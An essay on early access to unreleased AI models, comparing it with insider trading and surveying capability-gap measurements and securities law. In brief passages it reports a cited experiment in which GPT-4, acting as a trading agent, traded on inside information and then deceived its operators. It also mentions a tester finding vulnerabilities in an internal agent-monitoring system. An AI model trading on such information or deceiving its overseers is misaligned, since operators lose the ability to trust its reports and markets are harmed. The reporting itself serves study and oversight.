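# Privileged access to unreleased AI models: how it compares with insider trading, and which remedies carry over

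## Who uses AI models before the public, and what counts as inside information

Staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and in April the company gave a small number of partner organizations access, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had by then found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, and that ordinary customers could not use it.

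AI developers have long used their models before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they sell. The claim rests on the word of more than two dozen anonymous sources, who also described a debate inside the companies over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally.

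People with early access to an unreleased AI model have something that others want and cannot yet buy. Securities regulators have dealt for decades with a related problem, insider trading, in which people buy or sell shares based on important confidential information in breach of a duty not to exploit it. Whether the two problems are similar enough to share remedies depends on exactly what people with early access have.

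A *restricted model* is an AI model, or a less limited version of one, that only its developer or chosen outsiders may use. A *public model* is one that any ordinary customer can use. The first definition includes less limited versions because developers now sell the same model in more than one form. For example, Anthropic released one model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It released the same model to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. *Privileged access* is permission to use a restricted model. *Tiered access* is an arrangement that gives different groups different models, safeguards or dates of access.

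### The groups with privileged access

Stix and colleagues describe several levels of access inside a company. A model may be available to the whole staff, including contractors, to teams selected by expertise, seniority or security clearance, or to a handful of leaders. In the narrowest case, only the chief executive has access, and even the board does not. Restricting access leaves fewer people who could misuse the model, but also fewer who could notice misuse and object. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, likewise warns that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

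Outsiders can seldom tell which of these groups has a given model. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a company has used its model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal use. It proposes disclosures that include the approximate number of employees with access and their seniority.

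Partners are outsiders to whom a developer gives access to an unreleased model for their own work. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a much smaller research company, had instances of a non-public Anthropic model for its own research system. That system proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008, as described in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Some head starts are trivial by comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model went to a limited set of organizations on launch day and to all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days.

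Governments test AI models before public release, use them, and sometimes control who else gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organizations, to test it for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons development. A government may also want a model for policy work or national security, and Stix and colleagues expect some governments to demand access and others to be given it voluntarily. According to announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored an earlier model, Mythos 5, to a set of US organizations only after export controls on it had ended and the US government had approved.

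Outside testers have access for a narrower purpose, to find faults. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such a tester may learn confidential facts about the company even if they earn nothing from using a model. Stix and colleagues add that AI systems are users too, increasingly calling on other models with or without human oversight.

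### Three features of internal use

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organization Apollo Research, describe three features of internal use: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

A company can use a model internally with lower safeguards because it has access at every stage of development, including before the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat, which gives staff a reason to do without them. An internal model may also have access to things that no customer's copy can reach, such as the company's computing clusters, its source code or the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its successor. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that all this was largely conjecture.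 Anthropic has since confirmed that a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview existed. Before widespread internal use, it also held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was the first such review, so earlier Claude models went to staff without one.

Stix and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean an internal group's ability and permission to use a system before its external release. This access can include control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An employee who could rewrite those instructions could tell the model to act in their own interest.

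Privileged application is what people do with the access. Stix and colleagues grade it by how much work people give the model, from help with everyday queries, to support for part of someone's work, to a virtual worker that runs whole projects or replaces a team. They regard AI research as the most consequential use, since a model that speeds up research helps to build a better model, which speeds up research further. The number of people with access is therefore a poor guide to the advantage, because a team of ten using a restricted model to design the next one may gain more than a thousand employees using it to tidy their email.

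The size of the benefit depends on whether one measures staff productivity or the pace of AI progress. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold mean gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. But Anthropic cautioned that doubling each person's output would fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

### Inside information, materiality and rent

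*Inside information* is material nonpublic information, meaning facts not yet public that a reasonable investor would think important. Many such facts concern events that may never happen. US courts judge how important such a fact is by weighing the event's probability against its magnitude, following a 1988 Supreme Court decision about secret merger talks.

Suppose that shares in a listed AI developer trade at $100 and that no outsider knows of its new model. A release would lift the price to $120, and staff put the chance of a release this quarter at 30 percent. The expected effect is 0.30 × $20 = $6 a share, or 6 percent, and most investors would want to know about it. If the model then passes its safety review and the chance rises to 80 percent, the expected effect rises to $16 before any release. By contrast, a minor update to an old product that is 90 percent certain and would move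 the price by ten cents has an expected effect of nine cents, which hardly any investors would care about. The law sets no percentage at which a fact becomes material, so this calculation helps to rank cases, but borderline cases still require judgment.

A fact about a model can be material to companies that had no part in making it. For example, news that a model can do the job of an expensive software package matters to shareholders of the company that makes the package. Insider trading also doesn't have to involve shares. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports insider-trading charges against a Google employee who, according to the FBI, used company data to win bets on Polymarket, a site where people wager on future events. The charges are allegations, but they illustrate how someone can profit from confidential information even when no AI model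 is involved.

*Selective disclosure* means telling some outsiders material facts before telling the public. For example, a developer might tell a fund manager on Friday that its new model will ship on Tuesday. Regulation FD, a US rule adopted in 2000, bars listed companies from giving investors and market professionals this kind of private notice. Privileged access usually involves some disclosure, because a partner who tries a restricted model for an afternoon learns that it exists and roughly how good it is, regardless of the trial's purpose under the contract.

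The other kind of gain is what economists call *rent*, which is income from exclusive control of something scarce, beyond what was needed to bring it into use. If a developer would have built a model for an expected return of $1.2 billion and exclusive use brings in $2 billion, the rent is $0.8 billion. The first $1.2 billion repays cost and risk, and if a rule took it away, the developer might not build the model at all. High profit alone therefore does not show that an access arrangement is unfair.

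### Information and capability

Knowing when a model will ship or what it can do is information, while access to the model is a capability. People often get both together and can profit from either, but publication affects the two very differently.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but published a system card of more than two hundred pages, with test scores and accounts of the model's failures. Any investor could then learn how good the model was at finding software flaws, so that fact lost any trading value it had. The partners kept their advantage in finding flaws, because other readers of the card still could not run the model.

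Someone with inside information can trade on it only until the news is out, but access to a restricted model can stay profitable after its capabilities are announced. For example, a firm that earns an extra $1 million a week from a restricted model collects $26 million over 26 weeks, even if everything the model can do is announced in week two, unless the announcement spurs a rival to catch up sooner. The length of the advantage depends on the *calendar lag*, the time between insiders' first use of a model and its public release. Its weekly size depends on the *capability gap*, how much more the best restricted model can do than the best public one. If companies keep some models in-house permanently, as their employees are now debating, the lag for those models never ends, and the advantage lasts until someone else builds an equal.

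Mathematics provides a clear example because mathematicians publish what they find. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. The model proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from at least 41.6 percent. Every mathematician could read the proof and build on it. Mills reported that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version to prove the hypothesis itself. PSI had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its system had its proof during the third day of the run, and the company then set it to work on related open problems.

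The distinction between an advantage in information and an advantage in capability is not always sharp. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can use the model, so in this one case publication also provides access. An advantage in capability also shrinks as public models improve, though whoever had it may keep the patents, customers and successor models they gained in the meantime. The distinction still holds for most arrangements, and it determines which remedies can work. Disclosing information to everyone at the same time removes an unfair advantage in information, but it doesn't remove an advantage in capability, because knowing about a model doesn't give people the use of it. A remedy for that advantage has to change who may use the model, what they may do with it or who keeps the proceeds.

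Some cases are mixed, because a restricted model can discover a fact that moves prices. Suppose a bank's security team, using such a model with permission, finds a serious flaw in the main product of a supplier, a listed software company. If there is a 40 percent chance that the flaw becomes public and cuts the share price by 15 percent, the expected effect is again 6 percent. The flaw is now a nonpublic fact that clearly matters to investors. Its trading value will vanish once the company announces it, but the model will still be valuable because the team can use it to examine another supplier's product the next morning. The model may have found the flaw in the supplier's confidential code, or in a program that anyone can buy and inspect, in which case the finding looks more like the work of a diligent analyst with an unusually good tool. Insider-trading law treats these two sources very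 differently, although people without the model are at much the same disadvantage in both cases.

### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone judging an access arrangement can save work by taking the questions in order. If the gap is negligible, there is little to remedy. Nobody can say whether a restriction is worth imposing without first estimating the profit and the risk.

1. How far does the restricted model lead the best public one, in time and in what it can do?
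2. Do the people with access hold inside information, and would trading on it break the law?
3. How much does the access earn them, and how much of that is rent?
4. Will the lead fade when the public catches up, or can its holders turn it into lasting power?
5. Does the restriction prevent enough harm to justify the advantage it gives?
6. If some of the advantage is unjustified, what rule would remove it, and who could detect a breach and punish it?

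## Measuring how far restricted models lead public ones

Calendar lag, L, is the number of months between the day insiders first used a model and the day ordinary customers could. For GPT-4, L was about six months.

Turning months into capability also takes a rate of progress. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every d months. Insiders are already using what the public will get in L months, and over that time the measure doubles L/d times. The insiders' lead is therefore

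2^(L/d)

If the measure doubles every six months, a three-month lag gives restricted models a lead of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4 times. If progress speeds up so that the measure doubles every three months, the same lag gives a lead of 2 times, and a nine-month lag gives a lead of 8 times. To keep the lead at about 1.4 times, a developer would then have to cut its lag to six weeks.

METR's time horizon is a common yardstick. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person would need for it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. METR previously estimated that time horizons double every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's update for 2026, they now grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. If public models lag restricted ones by three months, the restricted models' time horizons would be 1.3 times as long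 at the old pace and 1.8 times as long at the new one. The same analysis includes a forecast that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

A model's usefulness to a firm doesn't necessarily double when its time horizon does. If a model moves from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, a firm whose jobs take three hours may gain a great deal, but a firm whose jobs all take ten minutes gains nothing. Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that they are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's own set. With differences that large, a lead on one kind of task is weak evidence of a lead on another.

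### How the public ends up with less

A developer may keep a model in-house permanently, or sell only a weaker copy of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a doctoral student who expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and "distill" it for customers, which means training a cheaper model to imitate it.

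More often, the public has to wait for a model to be released. Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the leading school mathematics competition. OpenAI did not plan to release that model for months.

Safeguards can leave a gap between restricted and public models even when there is no lag. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model and are equally good for writing a marketing plan. But a security researcher whose requests are blocked by Fable 5's safeguards may get less from it than from an older model that allows them. Waiting won't help that researcher unless Anthropic relaxes the safeguards or a rival sells a less strict model.

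Quotas and prices have a similar effect. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives figures from METR's November study of Anthropic for an unreleased model METR calls Model 4. On a typical test of autonomous coding, the model read about 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. At an assumed price of $5 per million, one attempt would cost $50 and a hundred would cost $5,000. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they now give ten ideas at once to an internal system of AI agents and see which one works. A customer with a small budget or a daily cap has to choose one idea, even with the same model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. If this offhand figure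 is even roughly right, computing power may matter more than the release date.

Insiders can also adapt a model to their own work. Delaney and Acharya point out that Google's engineers have a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, that the company trained on its proprietary data and does not sell. Customers who use the ordinary Gemini don't benefit from that training.

The formula covers only the wait before public release. Measuring the other mechanisms requires giving the restricted and public versions the same task, each under the limits its real users face, and comparing the results.

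### How large the gap is now

Most people who know the size of the gap have access to the restricted models. The sources who told Mills that unreleased models are "far more powerful" than public ones gave no measurements. They said that the models had not yet surpassed human intellect across virtually every field, but that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Outsiders can see some of the gap, since an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

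METR has come closest to measuring this lead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

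The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, 4.1 points above the public Claude Opus 5.5 at 174.5. Because the index has no natural zero, this difference is not meaningful as a percentage, but dividing it by the yearly rise in scores converts it into time. METR found that Anthropic's scores were climbing by about 29 points a year, so 4.1 points is about 1.7 months of progress. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, the same difference would have taken 3.3 months.

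Other comparisons give different estimates. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph share dates with public ones, and took each pair to be versions of the same model. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April. *Over eight months of progress in two*, using scores read off a graph, puts it about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. If the two sets of scores are comparable, Anthropic's lead over its own public models was smaller in October than in April.

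A lead of seven weeks is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, because Mills's article appeared a month after METR had finished its work at Anthropic, and newer models may have arrived by then. The index is also based on well-specified tasks, so it could easily miss the kind of ability needed to prove a famous conjecture. Mills's sources, many of them alarmed by what they had seen, may have overstated the difference. Finally, a seven-week lead means a larger difference than it used to, because models now change faster.

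Staff surveys make the gap look bigger. In June, Anthropic's employees informally reported working about 5 times faster with Mythos 5 than without AI. In October, they reported working about 12 times faster with Model 4. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found the higher figure plausible. Progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as researchers' labor, so doubling its pace might require researchers to work about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

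### How fast the doubling time is shrinking

The size of any lead depends heavily on d, and METR's study is mainly about whether d has fallen. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

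The table shows what these figures would do to the insiders' lead if the doubling time had been six months before the speed-up.

| Speed-up | Doubling time (months) | Lead from a 3-month lag | Lead from a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.1 times | 5.5 | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 4.3 | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 3.2 | 1.9 times | 7.2 times |
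| 2.9 times | 2.1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |

The uncertainty is tolerable for a short lag but very large for a long one, so any single figure for the lead based on a nine-month lag is a guess.

The study has limits that outsiders can't fix. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and that results on tasks with clear answers may not hold for messier work.

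People also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic may just have been later than OpenAI in benefiting from large-scale training in reasoning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

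METR tested whether Anthropic had made only a single jump. It fitted two forecasts to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, then compared them with the scores of later ones. The forecast of a lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points, and the forecast of a one-time jump missed by 3.9. But nostalgebraist accepts that the faster pace has lasted, so this test can't settle the argument. The future gap depends on whether the pace keeps increasing. If Anthropic has made a one-time switch to a faster pace, d will stay near its present value. If AI assistance is the cause and keeps improving, d will keep falling, and each month of lag will be worth more than the last.

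### Whether the gap will widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between restricted and public models to widen, because faster progress makes the same lag in time a larger gap in capability. Patel also expects the lag itself to grow, because releasing a model takes so much work. The company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and publicity, and teach the model skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model.

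Patel also gives two motives a company might have for keeping its models internal. Releases may provoke the public or the government if each one threatens the jobs of another group of office workers, while internal use attracts less notice. A company also has less reason to release models if it believes it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Patel would respond with a rule tying internal use to public release.

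The first point is arithmetic and holds whenever d falls. The others are predictions, and the one about release work seems the weakest, because models that speed up research can also write filters and interfaces. However, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and AI can't shorten a waiting period that a company imposes on itself.

Researchers were already expecting something like this in 2025. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them that August and September, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. They asked whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The count in the study's abstract is higher,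 with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The team recruited partly by searching for papers on self-improving AI and partly by asking participants to suggest others, so the sample was small and leaned toward people interested in the subject, and the results can't represent the whole field. The team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

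The participants' reasons are more useful. Twelve mentioned that a company would not want to help its competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case serving customers would have to be very profitable to be as good a use of computing power as research.

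Ten participants, however, mentioned money as a reason to release. One startup founder said that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show growing revenue to do it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. A company that stopped selling its best models would put that growth at risk as soon as a rival offered something better.

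Rivals also limit the gap, because the public can buy from any developer. If one developer never releases its best model, but a competitor reaches the same level four months later and sells its model immediately, the effective lag is four months. With a doubling time of three months, the lead is about 2.5 times. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. If they match today's restricted models in nine months, the lead can't exceed 8 times at the same doubling time, even if every closed developer stops selling. This limit could weaken, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger public ones, and they can't do this with a model that nobody outside the company can use.

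Leaks are of limited help to the public. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models, according to Delaney and Acharya. That information might help a rival catch up, but it gave no customer a better model. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A leak like this closes the gap between restricted and public models, but only for whoever finds it and only while the access works.

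Whether a gap lasts depends on both the release lag and how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes a new model every three months and releases each one after two, customers have its latest model for one month in every three. If it releases each one after four months, they never have its latest model, because the next one is finished before the last one goes on sale. A gap therefore lasts when no rival fills it and the lag is longer than the interval between new models. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, even a two-month lag would keep its staff permanently ahead of its customers, although some of the three may have been early versions of models it later sold.

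### Common errors

It is easy to underestimate the lead by measuring it from the date a developer announces a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after its staff began using it. With a doubling time of three months, counting from the announcement would miss a factor of about 1.4. Public release dates can also mislead if most customers spend weeks on a waiting list.

Leaving restricted models out of the trend makes progress look slower than it is. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Outsiders will therefore tend to underestimate the lag and overestimate the doubling time, and both errors make the lead look smaller.

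Old tests are poor at measuring the gap because good models get nearly everything right. If a public model scores 96 percent and a restricted one 98, the restricted model may be slightly or vastly better, and if 2 percent of the questions are faulty, the scores can't reliably separate the two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every three months, that more than twelvefold range covers nearly eleven months of progress, so the estimate is too imprecise to reveal a three-month lag. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Even in METR's study of Anthropic, dropping three doubtful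 tests out of fifteen raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, more than a quarter of its lead over Opus 5.5.

Some comparisons use the wrong version of the model. A developer may publish a score obtained without safeguards and with a large computing budget, while customers use a version that refuses some requests and caps usage. To measure the advantage a security firm gets from restricted access, an evaluator should run the firm's version and the public version on real security work and count refusals as failures.

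Developers' own estimates also need checking. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgment in November, after Anthropic had trained at least two newer models.

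## Testing an access arrangement against insider-trading law

The US Congress has never defined insider trading. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deceptive practices in buying and selling securities. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under it in 1942, bans fraud in similarly general terms. Manabat notes in *Artificial Insider* that the rule does not mention insider trading. Judges therefore had to decide when a trader who keeps quiet commits fraud, and their answer has changed over time.

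### From equal access to breach of duty

In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur, an American mining company, drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of it. The president told the exploration team to keep the result secret while the company bought the surrounding land. Over the next four and a half months, several insiders and people they had reportedly tipped raised their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and bought options on 12,300 more. The shares closed at $17.38 on the day drilling began and sold for $58.25 a month after the company announced the find.

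In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it to the public or abstain from trading, because investors on a public exchange may expect "relatively equal access to material information." Disclosure also had to reach the public before insiders could act. One director ordered 2,000 shares just before 10:20 a.m., minutes after the company had read its announcement to reporters. The court held this was too early because the news did not appear on the Dow Jones ticker until 10:54. An employee who trades seconds after an AI developer posts a launch announcement also risks having traded too early.

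The decision remained the leading authority on insider trading for the next decade, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*. The case of Vincent Chiarella followed. He worked for a financial printer in New York, where he handled announcements of takeover bids in which the companies' names were blank or false. He worked out which companies were the targets and bought their shares. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months, and a jury convicted him on 17 counts.

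In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that silence is fraud only when the trader has a duty to speak. Having nonpublic information did not create that duty, and Chiarella owed none to the people who sold him their shares because he was a stranger to them. The Court left open whether he had defrauded the bidders, whose secret he had used, because the jury had not considered that theory. The SEC soon closed the gap for takeover bids with Rule 14e-3, but in other cases prosecutors now had to identify a relationship that the trader had betrayed.

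*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) applied this reasoning to tips. A former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the securities analyst Raymond Dirks that the company's success rested on fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares. Tripp's *Access, Efficiency, and Fairness in Dirks v. SEC* explains that the Supreme Court derived the recipient's duty from the insider's. Insiders who tip breach that duty only if they seek a personal benefit. The former officer had wanted to expose the fraud, so neither he nor Dirks had breached a duty. The same reasoning could protect an investor who sells after an AI company's employee warns, for no personal gain, that the company is hiding a dangerous model.

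The Court in *Dirks* added that outsiders such as lawyers and consultants can become temporary insiders if a company gives them secrets for its own purposes and expects them to keep them confidential. FindLaw therefore describes the rule as still quite broad, even after the Court narrowed it. A partner testing an unreleased model might well qualify as a temporary insider.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* columnist had told two stockbrokers what upcoming columns would contain, and their trades made about $690,000. The justices split evenly on whether this was securities fraud but held unanimously that it was mail and wire fraud, because the confidential business information was the newspaper's property. Wire fraud does not require a trade in securities, so the ruling can also apply to other ways of profiting from an employer's secrets.

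*United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) answered the question left open in *Chiarella*. James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He did not work on the deal and owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The Court adopted the *misappropriation theory*, under which a person commits securities fraud by secretly using confidential information to trade, in breach of a duty to its source. Because the fraud lies in deceiving the source, someone who tells the source that they plan to trade does not violate section 10(b), although they may break other laws.

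In *Salman v. United States* (2016), a Citigroup banker had passed news of deals to his brother, who passed it on to Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. Salman argued that the banker had gained no personal benefit, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that giving information to a relative who trades on it is benefit enough. An AI engineer who tells a sister about a launch so that she can buy shares is therefore liable even if the engineer is not paid.

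### Trading in another company's shares

A new AI model may affect the share prices of many companies besides its developer, so it matters whether an employee's duty to their employer also covers trading in those companies' shares. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another drug company, expecting investors to bid up the shares of similar firms. He made about $107,000. The SEC sued, calling this "shadow trading", and in April 2024 a California jury found him liable. The judge ordered him to pay $321,000 (Law360, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*).

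The trial court considered the secret information from Medivation to be material to Incyte because the two companies belonged to the same small part of the drug market. The law firm Proskauer lists three grounds on which the jury could have found a breach of duty: Medivation's insider-trading policy, the confidentiality agreement Panuwat had signed, and the general duty of an employee entrusted with secrets. The policy barred trading in other listed companies, "including all significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors." Panuwat argued that this list was complete and that Incyte was not on it. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so nobody knows which ground persuaded it.

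The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on June 11, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled since. According to *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), by the law firm Akin, Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and suggested that one legally wrong jury instruction would require a new trial. Judge Nguyen was more doubtful of Panuwat's arguments. Akin expected Panuwat to win a new trial at most. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

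### The European approach

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, bases its ban on the information a trader has, not on a betrayed relationship. Inside information is precise, not public, relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities, and would probably have a significant effect on their price if published. People who have such information through their job, profession, duties or shareholding, or through crime, may not use it to trade. The ban also covers anyone else who has the information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader deceived anyone.

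Chiarella would have lost under these rules because he got the information through his job. Asking the source for permission to trade would not have helped O'Hagan. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), holding that when a company insider trades while holding inside information, courts may presume that the insider used it unless the insider shows otherwise.

The European test is harder for a regulator to meet when a future event is unlikely. US law weighs an event's probability together with its magnitude, so a 5 percent chance of a product that would halve a rival's share price has an expected effect of 2.5 percent and might be material. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the Court of Justice held that information about a future event is precise only if the event has a realistic prospect of happening, however large its effect would be, so a 5 percent chance may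 not be enough. But a present fact, such as a finished model's test results, can be inside information in its own right.

### The elements to prove

In Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, lawyers at the firm Skadden set out the main elements of a US case:

1. Someone bought or sold a security. A decision to keep shares does not count, even if inside information prompted it.
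2. The trader acted on the basis of the information. Some courts require proof of use, while others accept that the trader knew it at the time. The SEC's own rule requires only awareness.
3. The information was material and nonpublic.
4. The trade breached a duty of trust, owed either to the company's shareholders or to the source of the information.
5. The trader acted with intent to deceive, or something close to it. Lawyers call this *scienter*.

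If the trader received a tip, the case also requires that the person who gave it received a personal benefit. According to Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, the trial court in *Panuwat* held that the SEC did not have to show that Panuwat knew his employer prohibited the trades.

Michael and colleagues add that no reported case has dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. They expect the SEC to look for intent in the people who chose the model's data, set its permissions and reviewed its output. Instructions to the model may not be enough to prevent insider trading. Manabat describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure, traded on inside information and then deceived its operators about it.

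### Five cases

**An engineer bets on a release date.** Suppose an engineer at an AI developer knows a model will ship on Tuesday and bets on that date in a prediction market. Both legal systems would forbid the engineer from buying the developer's shares instead. But a bet on a date is usually not a security, so Rule 10b-5 does not cover it. US prosecutors can turn to wire fraud, following *Carpenter*, or to a rule similar to 10b-5 that covers fraud in commodities and swaps. Federal regulators take swaps to include many such bets. The charges against a Google employee over bets on Polymarket may show how far the commodities and swaps rule extends to trading abroad, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. The European regulation applies to financial instruments linked to EU trading venues, so it probably doesn't cover a bet on an offshore site, which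 would leave the matter to national law.

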